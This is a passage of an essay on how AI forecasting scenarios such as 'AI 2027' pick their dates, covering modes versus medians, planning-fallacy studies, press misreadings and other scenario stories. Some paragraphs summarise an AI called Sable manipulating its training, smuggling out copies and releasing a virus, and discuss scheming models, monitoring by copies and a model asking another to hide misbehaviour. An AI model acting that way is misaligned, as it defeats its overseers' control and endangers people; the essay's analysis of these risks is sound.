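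The commenter suggests a remedy from physics. Physicists describe a box of gas by choosing an overall quantity they care about and working out its most likely value, rather than by giving the most likely arrangement of its particles. A forecaster could do this with the number of major breakthroughs by a given date. A storyteller could decide how many shocks a typical future contains and write a story with that many, accepting that the particular shocks will almost certainly be wrong.

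### How finely to divide the outcomes

This remedy requires the writer to decide what counts as one outcome, and that decision can change which outcome is most likely. Lifland thinks that, for this reason, most of the choices in a scenario don't have a well-defined mode.

His clearest example is the goals that an AI ends up with. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there is a 30% chance that the AI has the goals its developers intended and a 70% chance that it has other goals, split among ten possibilities of at most 15% each. If the writer chooses from all eleven possibilities at once, the intended goals are the most likely, and the story has a well-behaved AI. If the writer first asks whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its developers, the more likely answer is yes, and the writer then chooses the most likely of the other goals. The probabilities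 are the same in both cases, but one story may end well and the other in disaster.

The AI Futures Project first chose misalignment, which its writers thought more likely than not in this scenario. They then picked a specific goal, which Lifland thought unlikely.

He gave a similar account of the technical breakthroughs in the story. Each improvement to AI algorithms is unlikely in any given month, so a writer who considers them one by one each month may never include one, or may include one very late. If the writer instead asks whether some breakthrough will come before the superhuman coder, the answer is probably yes, and the writer can then choose the most plausible candidates. This is how AI 2027 came to include "neuralese", in which a model reasons in streams of numbers rather than words, just before coding becomes fully automatic. Lifland wasn't sure that any single breakthrough in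 the story had even a 50% chance of coming so quickly.

Likewise, a writer who asks every month whether the shock will happen that month will answer no 30 times in a row, but one who asks whether a shock will happen in the next 30 months will answer yes. The result of the tree also changes if the writer counts everything that can follow a release as one outcome, "the public learns what the model can do". That outcome has a 60% chance, which makes it more likely than the leak.

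None of these divisions is the correct one, so an author who calls a story the most likely path has to say which differences between paths count. The most useful division probably separates outcomes that call for different decisions. Whether an AI is misaligned matters to almost everyone who might act on the story, but its exact goal matters mostly to people trying to prevent misalignment.

Lifland described something close to this on AXRP. The team tried to depict what it thought most likely for high-level matters, such as timelines, misalignment and the government's involvement, and then filled in details it knew were unlikely. This is a sensible way to write a scenario, but it differs from writing a story purely by asking what happens next.

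### The planning fallacy

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, made the best-known argument that AI 2027 is too smooth. He praised the story and agreed with much of it, but thought that repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy. Someone renovating a house, for example, might list the steps, allow a reasonable time for each, and still finish far behind schedule.

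Harms listed some events that could disrupt the story: huge tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, or the discovery that a crucial chief executive is a criminal. Some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed AI up. But he argued that these can't speed it up as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation would slow it down. So although his most likely story had humans losing control only slightly later than in AI 2027, his median date was around 2030 or 2031.

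The dramatic events in AI 2027, such as the theft of Agent-2's weights and the leak of the safety memo, result from the AI race itself, and in the racing ending none of them delays the leading company for long. The AI Futures Project's timelines forecast also assumes that no outside shocks occur.

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave an early account of the planning fallacy. They use the example of a building that will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather or other problems. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. If there are ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

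They blame the error on what they call an internal approach, in which the planner thinks about the parts of this particular project. They recommend an external approach, asking how long similar projects usually take. They say adding slack to the original plan rarely works because the new estimate stays too close to the old one.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested these ideas in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, a set of five studies with university students. In one, they asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 34 days, but they took an average of 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their own prediction. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, the students gave estimates averaging 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by the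 dates they gave. Students who predicted later dates did generally finish later, with a correlation of 0.77.

In another study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans and how the work would go, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about problems that might come up. Predicting this way looks a lot like writing a story one likely step at a time. But Buehler and colleagues found no sign that students who thought about the past made better predictions.

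They then tried to correct the bias in 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Students who received no special instructions finished an average of 1.3 days later than they had predicted. Those who recalled how earlier assignments had gone did little better, finishing a day later than predicted. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. They finished an average of only 0.1 days later than predicted, and 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who received no special instructions.

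But the typical error was about the same size in every group, at just under two days. The extra questions had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of the optimists. Moving the dates in an AI story later might likewise make it less biased without making it much more accurate.

Another possible fix is to imagine how things could go wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. In their first experiment, 78 students each described a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing an assignment. Outside raters scored the scenarios for optimism on a scale from 1 to 10. The realistic ones averaged 7.4, much closer to the best-case average of 8.5 than to the worst-case average of 2.7. The realistic scenarios included about one problem for every two students, while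 the worst-case ones included nearly six problems each.

Writing about those problems had no detectable effect on the students' final predictions, and 67% of the students finished later than they had predicted. In later experiments, students each wrote several scenarios, or wrote best and worst cases in different orders, but their final predictions still followed the optimistic scenarios. In two of these experiments, the pessimistic scenarios would have given more accurate dates.

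These findings may not apply to AI 2027, because the students were predicting their own work and the AI Futures Project was predicting other people's. Both research teams found that outsiders predict differently. In the last study by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicted when students from the computer exercise would finish. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers overestimated, predicting 8.5.

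Newby-Clark and colleagues found that outsiders do take bad scenarios seriously. They had students write optimistic or pessimistic scenarios about filing their tax returns, then showed each scenario to someone else. Readers of the optimistic scenarios expected the writer to file about 22 days before the deadline, while readers of the pessimistic ones expected about 6 days. The readers knew the writer had been told which kind of scenario to write, but it still influenced their predictions too much.

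Newby-Clark and colleagues suspect that the writers ignored bad scenarios because they wanted to finish early. That explanation doesn't fit the AI Futures Project, which would like superintelligence to come later. The researchers also warn that their results may not hold for groups or for tasks without deadlines. A group wrote AI 2027, and AI development has no deadline.

*Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have found that people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take. But *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate task times. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* offers another explanation for underestimates, which is that people misremember how long past tasks took. If that is right, good records should help more than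 more pessimistic stories, and AI forecasters at least have measurements of past progress to work from.

The psychological evidence against AI 2027 is therefore fairly weak. Harms's argument doesn't depend on it, though, because the arithmetic of long tails and many small risks applies even to an unbiased forecaster. That arithmetic shows that a step-by-step story leaves out delays, but not how long they will be.

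The external approach would be a natural way to estimate them, but it is hard to use here. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique and have few useful precedents. They also suggested that changing the question can sometimes make useful precedents available. New products may differ too much for their costs to be compared, for example, but one can still compare how far each went over budget. For AI, this could mean asking how late ambitious technologies tend to be relative to their forecasts, rather than how long it takes to build a superintelligence.

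Even a large shock may not delay AI soon enough to matter in a story this short. Harms originally expected trouble around Taiwan to slow AI by September 2027. He became less sure after Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a disruption to chip production takes time to take effect, since companies still have the chips they already bought.

### Putting the surprises back

Harms recognized that adding a few strange, important events would make AI 2027's overall strangeness more realistic, but that each particular event would probably be wrong. He expected people to look back on the story and call it too fast, and wished AI 2027 had warned of this more prominently. Lifland replied that perhaps it should have, though this might have been hard to do without losing credibility with many readers.

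Lifland has also described the method as a mixture. At each point the team looked for what felt most likely, but they also checked that the whole trajectory felt plausible and wasn't "too degenerate". They did this mostly by intuition, without calculating any probabilities. His reason for not always choosing the most likely event is the one the pixels illustrate. The real world will have many surprises, so a story made only of the most likely events wouldn't look like what the team actually expected.

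This rebuts the charge that the team followed a naive procedure, but it is a weaker defence of the result. Nobody outside the team can tell how much the plausibility check changed, and the finished story still has no major delay from outside the AI race. By August 2026 Lifland thought the team probably hadn't gone far enough. "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening", he told AXRP, though he noted that every such event would give critics something to attack.

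The team already had less tidy stories from its tabletop exercises, where nobody tries to choose the most likely event. Harms was curious how often each ending had occurred in those games and encouraged Kokotajlo to compile the statistics from his notes.

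## What the authors of AI 2027 said its date meant

In a footnote to the "best guess" sentence on the front page of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project explains that the authors disagree somewhat about timelines and that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts". The story instead depicts something like their mode. Readers who opened the footnote in April 2025 could learn that the authors thought AGI would probably arrive later than in the story.

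The footnote's "somewhat longer" doesn't give the size of the gap, which was one year for Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, and four years for Lifland, whose median was 2031. The footnote also gives a single mode for five people. In the AXRP interview with Filan in August 2026, Lifland recalled more loosely that the team members saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one. In an online exchange, one author put most of the team's modes at around 2027 or 2028.

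AI 2027 has a footnote to its claim about predictive accuracy, which says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "we emphatically are not doing this". Another footnote calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. That is a much weaker claim than naming the most likely year, and it allows two or three more years. Readers of the PDF edition met this weaker claim first, in the foreword. There the AI Futures Project repeats the sentence about the end of the decade, calls the finished scenario "plausible" and admits that much of it is guesswork. The foreword doesn't mention a mode or a median.

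Once the story reaches 2027, the AI Futures Project switches from a mode to a median, calling the pace of that year "roughly our median guess." The group's margin runs from five times slower to five times faster. If the year's progress began in January 2027, it would last until the end of 2031 at the slow end and take about ten weeks at the fast end. This margin covers only the pace, and the start date is uncertain as well.

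In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. According to a separate note, every forecaster considered 2027 one of the most likely years for it. In December 2025 the authors added that they had "slightly longer medians" after allowing for factors outside their model. Their example was Lifland's median of 2030, three years later than in the story.

In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other team members, including Alexander himself, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He also hoped the story would make "our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", which, counted from April 2025, means 2028 to 2030.

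His suggestion that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" implies about a 20% chance of events going at least that fast. That can't have been right for Kokotajlo if his median fell in 2028 and 2027 was his most likely year. With that median, he gave at least a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. He can't have thought arrival in 2028 more likely than in 2027, so he must have given at least a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. That chance was also below 50%, or his median would have been earlier. For Kokotajlo, the story was therefore somewhere between a 50th and a 75th percentile fast scenario. The label fits Lifland better, since his median was 2031.

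Jurkovic, who built the timelines model with Lifland, seems to have held a view close to Kokotajlo's. In the comments on Harms's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a forecaster who is apparently Jurkovic gives a median for AGI in the second half of 2028 but calls the story's progression close to "my modal timeline". Harms also looked at the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031. Their definitions of AGI differ from the AI Futures Project's, but it was not unusual in the spring of 2025 for a forecast's most likely date to be earlier than its median.

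### Where 2027 came from

The date began as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which had been 2027 for just over a year when the team started the first draft in January 2024. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo felt AI was already very good at most things except tasks that take many steps over a long time (long-horizon agency), and that the main job left was to train it for those. Lifland's median was 2038.

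AI 2027 used Kokotajlo's date because it was supposed to represent his view. Lifland later explained that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date somewhere between their views, but he hadn't really considered it, since 2027 seemed plausible enough to him and Kokotajlo was leading the project. He also thinks he gave some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure this made a difference. Catchiness was not an explicit consideration.

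When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team considered moving the plot back by about a year but decided against it. Kokotajlo said that the revision would have taken a lot of extra time and wouldn't really have changed the implications. He has also said that they would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. Alexander wrote in the launch post that they kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change".

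The authors therefore called 2027 a mode, though one of them had originally supplied it as a median. That can still be accurate, and for Kokotajlo it probably was. But by these accounts, the team never decided that a story should be set in the year they considered most likely. They had already set theirs in 2027 when their views shifted, and they kept the date because it was still close enough.

Kokotajlo disclosed the change in the footnote, a short post and a tweet or two, and he explained the difference between median and mode when Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* interviewed him. He later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the change.

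### How the medians have moved

Most of the AGI medians below come from the record the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. They are all-things-considered forecasts, not model outputs.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
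| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed |

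The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses at his median, based on the 30% and later 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which isn't quite the same as AGI. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

Lifland says that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because the people who believed in them tended to be those who worked on AI and AI safety. In 2022 he moved his median ten years earlier after finding that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He doesn't remember exactly why he changed it in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. For April 2025 he added a year to 2030, his median for the superhuman coder.

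Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about 30 years apart in 2021 and three years apart when AI 2027 came out, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. After publication, both medians moved later and then earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's was only about a year later than it had been at publication.

The medians for automated coding are earlier than those for AGI, and newspaper readers could easily confuse the two. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because both forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Both had put it at 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo cut it to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three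 years of work to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 once an automated coder exists. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

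The August update also corrected an ambiguity that affects every earlier row of the table. The authors admitted they had not been very clear about whether they were forecasting when a milestone would actually arrive or when it would arrive if everyone went as fast as was technically feasible. They had implied the first in writing, while some of them were explicitly assuming the second. All their forecasts from August on are of the second kind. Someone who expects governments to slow AI down should give a later median for the first question than for the second, so part of any earlier difference between two forecasters could have come from answering different questions.

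In the same update, Lifland was glad he had set his old forecast for the superhuman coder later than his model's median, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. In November, within three months of that update, he and his colleagues changed their minds again in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much.

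When a forecaster gives a single year more than a 50% chance, that year is both the mode and the median, because less than half of the probability is left for all other years. So 2027 has become the median year for the superhuman AI researcher for all of these forecasters. They disagree more about AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI. They put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so at least one forecaster's median falls before the end of 2027 and at least one falls later.

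### What the newspapers reported

Six weeks after the launch, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times*. The interview was titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* and also carried the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A headline writer who relied on the title *AI 2027* would have had little reason to suspect that Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

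On 22 November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the front page of AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the authors write that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their modal year at the time of publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". This moved the old footnote's content into the main text, still without figures for the medians but with a link to the authors' latest forecasts. That month, Kokotajlo wrote publicly that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the story, and that his answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

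The paragraph didn't prevent further misunderstandings. At the end of December the AI Futures Project released its new model, and the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc*'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In its January reply, the group restated the authors' view, unchanged since April 2025, that AGI and superintelligence might come soon and that nobody could confidently name the year.

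The reply lists two other mistakes, besides the false confidence and the comparison of the old mode with a single run of the new model. The *Washington Post* compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a tweet. Four papers, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*, attributed the default forecast on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs.

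Such mistakes can add up. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Someone who compared the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the story, with Lifland's new median of January 2035 would find a delay of seven years. If they attributed that delay to Kokotajlo, they would report nearly three times his actual change.

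The authors accepted some blame for not displaying their old medians and new mode more prominently. They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs, although the page already said whose inputs it used. They have a better defence against the claim that they had been sure of 2027, because they had emphasised their uncertainty several times in AI 2027. A reporter who wrote that they were confident had missed this.

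Even close readers confused the median with the mode. In a discussion of how well AI 2027 had held up, one commenter wrote that its authors had repeatedly called the story faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had called it faster than their median.

### Should they have chosen a later year?

In another online discussion, a commenter asked why the authors picked 2027 when their medians were later. The commenter thought 2029 or 2030 was the obvious choice, and that using the most likely year instead felt a bit disingenuous.

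This is weak as a charge of dishonesty, given the footnote and Alexander's "Sort of no", but the commenter's practical argument is better. Even 2030 sounds like science fiction to the general public, so a later date would have made the story only slightly less urgent. And if 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will conclude that these forecasters are always wrong and ignore the rest of the story, including the parts that don't depend on the year.

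The authors' own forecasts support this worry, since by their estimates the story would probably look too early.

But a later date would only have reduced that risk. A story set at the median still has an even chance of looking too early. The forecaster in the earlier example, whose median was five years away, would have had to set the story in 2035 to cut that chance to 20%. The milestone would then have had an 80% chance of arriving before its date in the story, and the story would have been a poor warning if it did.

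Keeping a story at the median is also hard because the median changes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2029 within four months of AI 2027's publication, reached December 2030 by January, and was back to about mid-2029 by April. AI 2027 took more than a year to write, so a team that insisted on matching its current median might never publish.

Lifland replied to the commenter that using the mode is fine as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the author is transparent about it. The mode usually comes before the median, so the lower limit is the one that matters. The mode in the worked example is within the range, at the 20th percentile, but with a σ of 1.5 it would be too low, at the 7th.

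As a general rule for dating stories, though, Lifland's range is very wide. In the worked example it runs from May 2027 to early 2037, and a story set in 2027 would leave a very different impression from one set in 2037. Protecting readers therefore depends almost entirely on transparency about how a story's date relates to its authors' forecasts. AI 2027 was only moderately transparent, since it disclosed that its authors' medians were later but made it hard to find out by how much.

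Another commenter defended the date by comparing it to a project plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months might write out only four months of steps and leave the rest for delays, because the four-month version is easier for colleagues to follow and criticise. On this view, AI 2027 is the written-out version, while the 2028 and 2031 dates include the delays. The first commenter replied that "as expected" would then mean somewhere between 2028 and 2031, and 2027 would be what happens if nothing causes a delay. That seems correct. The comparison is a good reason to write out the steps, but not to put the date without delays in the title.

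The best argument for setting the story in 2027 is that people deserve a warning about a serious danger that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. A flood warning is not dishonest just because the river has only a 30% chance of bursting its banks. Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 was at least 25%, and governments prepare for much less likely disasters.

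This argument, however, turns the date into a warning about an early possibility, whereas AI 2027 presents its story mainly as a best guess, with predictive accuracy as the goal. Someone who warns of an early possibility should also say how probable it is. A third participant in the discussion suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That wording gives a rough probability for each date, which makes the two hard to confuse.

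A story can't give two dates for every event, but AI 2027 could have stated on its front page, without changing the plot, that Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by 2028 and Lifland even odds by 2031. The authors could have updated that sentence whenever either of them changed his mind. This would have taken an afternoon, and it would have answered both the commenter who found it disingenuous to use the mode and the reporters who needed an old median to compare with the new one.

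### The title

The title "AI 2027" is harder to defend than the date, because people repeat the title without the footnote. In a question to Lifland, Filan introduced the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027 as the striking claim "that made it into the name".

Some readers disliked the name without being sure why. One LessWrong commenter felt that "AI 2027" somehow fed on hype or added to it, and wondered whether the real problem was overconfident timelines or describing the future in detail from too little information. Someone replied that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can admit they were wrong if the prediction fails.

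The second half of that reply assumes that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance by the end of 2027 has little to correct if it hasn't happened by January 2028. The public will still think the forecast was wrong, because the title "AI 2027" reads like a prediction for that year. If superintelligence does arrive in 2027, the title will also lead people to credit the authors with more confidence than they had.

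By August 2026, Lifland still hadn't settled on one description of the date. He told Filan that the team had tried to depict what it thought was most likely on the most important points, including timelines, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode or whatever". Lifland's own median and mode were four years apart.

The group has kept putting years in its titles. The year in *AI 2040* is a goal, since the authors would like governments to delay superintelligence until then. Readers who take it for a forecast, as the earlier title made it easy to do, will come away with the opposite of the intended message. The full title of the November post is *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. That year is what the authors expect if nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition the title leaves out.

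Nine days after that post, the defence news site Defense One published an article by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Its full headline adds that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A reader can tell from "may" and "as soon as" that 2027 is an early possibility and that the expected date could be later.

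## Stories offered as illustrations

AI 2027 gave a date, and its authors spent more than a year explaining what they meant by it. Offering a story only as an illustration avoids this problem, but authors use illustrations for at least four purposes, and each commits them to something different.

A story can show that something could happen. Josh Clymer makes this modest claim in the title of *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, one of the stories the AI Futures Project recommends as a model for rivals. Every step in such a story has to be possible, so a single impossible step refutes it, but showing that the story is very unlikely doesn't.

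A story can also be a typical member of a class of futures. Someone who expects AI to change the economy gradually might write one gradual story with made-up companies. The companies don't matter, but the story should resemble most gradual futures in the ways the author cares about. The single most likely path can be atypical in those ways, as the earlier path without any shocks was.

A third purpose is to warn of a bad outcome that is likely enough to prepare for, even if it probably won't happen. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above C/L. An investor who could insure against a 38% fall in share prices by giving up 1% of a portfolio should do so if the chance of the fall is above about 2.6%, or somewhat less if the investor particularly dislikes large losses. Anyone who tells people to prepare is therefore claiming some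 minimum probability, even if they never work it out.

Lastly, an author may think that an ending is likely and could be reached by many routes, and tell a story about one of them. The author is then making a strong claim about the ending but claiming very little about the particular events that lead to it.

Readers sometimes disagree about which kind of claim a story supports. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), an essay on several ways AI could go badly, treats AI 2027 as a possibility that nobody can fully rule out yet. A commenter who admits to being biased replies that AI 2027 is "basically what's actually going to happen".

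### What six authors wrote about their own stories

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is only partly an illustration. In the preface to *What 2026 looks like*, he calls it a future history "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage", meaning that he knew of no similarly detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. This is a weak version of the claim that the story is the most likely path, since it covers only alternatives he knew about and allows for ties. He sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one, and he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

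He posted the same story on another forum, under the username kokotajlod, as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021). The label roughly fits the story's pace, although a whole sequence of events has no median. He later wrote that his median had been about 2029, and that in his unfinished draft of the next part, AI takes over in 2027 and the most extreme changes follow in 2028 or 2029.

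Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) is a series of essays about AI and the American state, also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The third essay describes a "default scenario" in which the government adapts slowly or not at all. AI that is indistinguishable from a human on most tasks becomes possible by 2029, private companies take over one public function after another, and by the 2040s the United States would be a failed state if not for scattered self-governing communities. Hammond defends the exercise by saying that "informed speculation is better than nothing, if only for scenario planning". "Default" can mean either what will happen if nobody acts or what will probably happen. To a reader who thinks governments usually do act, the first is a much weaker claim than the second.

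Rudolf Laine introduces *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* as a scenario of "how the future might go if current trends in AI continue". Laine thus allows that the trends may not continue, and that the future may go differently even if they do. Laine also calls the story "deliberately extremely specific", preferring concrete guesses to generalities. In it, AI becomes superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research in 2028, but no sudden intelligence explosion follows because AI research still depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power.

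Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell an extinction story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Barak's summary, an AI called Sable wants to escape and manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire. It smuggles out copies of itself and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology until humans can no longer live on Earth. The book's title makes this outcome conditional on someone building such an AI, but doesn't qualify it further with a word like "might".

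The sixth story, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is written as a memo from June 2028. The investment research firm Citrini Research wrote it with Alap Shah and published it in February 2026. In the memo, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who stop spending, default on loans and fall behind on their mortgages. The preface describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction", written in the hope that it will leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely but very large losses.

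| Story | Date | Stated status | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage" | None for the story; Kokotajlo later gave his median as about 2029 |
| *AI and Leviathan* | August–September 2023 | "default scenario", "informed speculation" | None for the story; one general outcome is "certain" |
| *A History of the Future* | Early 2025 | "how the future might go if current trends in AI continue" | None in the preface |
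| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | 2025 | "Might", in the title | None in the title |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | "If", in the title | No doubt about the ending in the title |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | February 2026 | "a scenario, not a prediction" | "left tail risks", with no figure in the preface |

None of these descriptions includes a percentage. The most confident statements, from Hammond and from Yudkowsky and Soares, are about the final outcome rather than the events leading to it.

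### When an ending is more predictable than the route

An ending can be easier to predict than any route to it. If a gambler bets a dollar on red 10,000 times at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red, the chance of finishing ahead is less than one in ten million. Every particular sequence of wins and losses is extremely unlikely, but nearly all the probability belongs to sequences in which the gambler loses money.

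The probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate routes to it. If 900 routes each have a 0.1% chance, the ending has a 90% chance. So Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that Sable's plot will almost certainly never happen and still be confident that everyone dies.

A long list of routes to an ending is not evidence for that ending, though. The gambler also wins in a vast number of sequences, and anyone can make a list longer by describing the same futures in finer detail. The prediction about the gambler is based on the number of red pockets. Someone who is sure of one ending for AI needs a similar argument, separate from any story, that nearly all the probability falls on routes to that ending.

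An argument that disaster is likely has to account for the ways it could be prevented. Suppose there will be ten independent opportunities to prevent it, such as a treaty, a technical fix or an accident frightening enough to make governments act. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chance of disaster is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For disaster to be 95% likely, each opportunity can have only about a 0.5% chance of working. Someone that confident must either be extremely pessimistic about every opportunity or have a reason to think they will all fail together. A possible reason is that an AI much cleverer than people could block both the treaty and the technical fix. The argument then depends on that claim about AI, however many routes to disaster the author can describe.

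Finding a weak step in one route barely changes the probability of the ending unless the other routes need that step too. Barak finds Sable less realistic than AI 2027 because Sable relies on a sudden jump in what AI can do. This objection does little to lower the probability of the ending, because AI 2027's racing branch also ends in human extinction and gets there through gradually improving systems.

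Barak's other objection is stronger. Both stories need an AI that secretly pursues its own long-term goal, and in July 2026 he wrote that current models mostly don't do this. They misread instructions or take forbidden shortcuts, but these failures usually relate to the task. One copy of a model can therefore monitor another without the two conspiring. In the comments, one person replied that scheming can arise whenever an AI's goals differ slightly from its developers' and it gets a good opportunity, which weak systems on short tasks rarely get. Another pointed to reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These replies don't establish that everyone dies, but they address the step Barak disputes, which a more detailed account of Sable's virus would not have done.

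In the second essay, Hammond expresses certainty about a broader claim. He writes that "regardless of what path we take", the US government of 2040 will look as different to people today as the government of the 1940s would have looked to people from before the industrial age. He separately argues that institutions are shaped by what it costs to monitor people, find information and strike bargains, and that AI will change all of these costs. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 partly because railways and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. He also notes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% within five years of competing with ride-sharing apps.

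This argument has the right form because it applies whether or not the government adapts. Either the government changes itself, or private companies take over its work, as in the default scenario, and what is left looks very different anyway. But the argument supports a large change much better than it supports the date. Institutions can lag behind technology for decades, and Hammond's own story is full of agencies that do. The ending is also vague, which makes it easier to be sure of than a narrower one but gives readers less to act on. Two people could look at the same government in 2040 and disagree about whether he had been right.

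Kokotajlo's separate argument was a set of trends. In a note he added after the release of ChatGPT, he describes the trends as the story's skeleton and the events as "flesh on those bones". One trend is the cost of training a large model, which falls a hundredfold in the story between 2020 and 2025, with a factor of ten from better hardware and another from better methods. He thought the trends led to an AI takeover in 2027, but he published the story only up to 2026 because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write.

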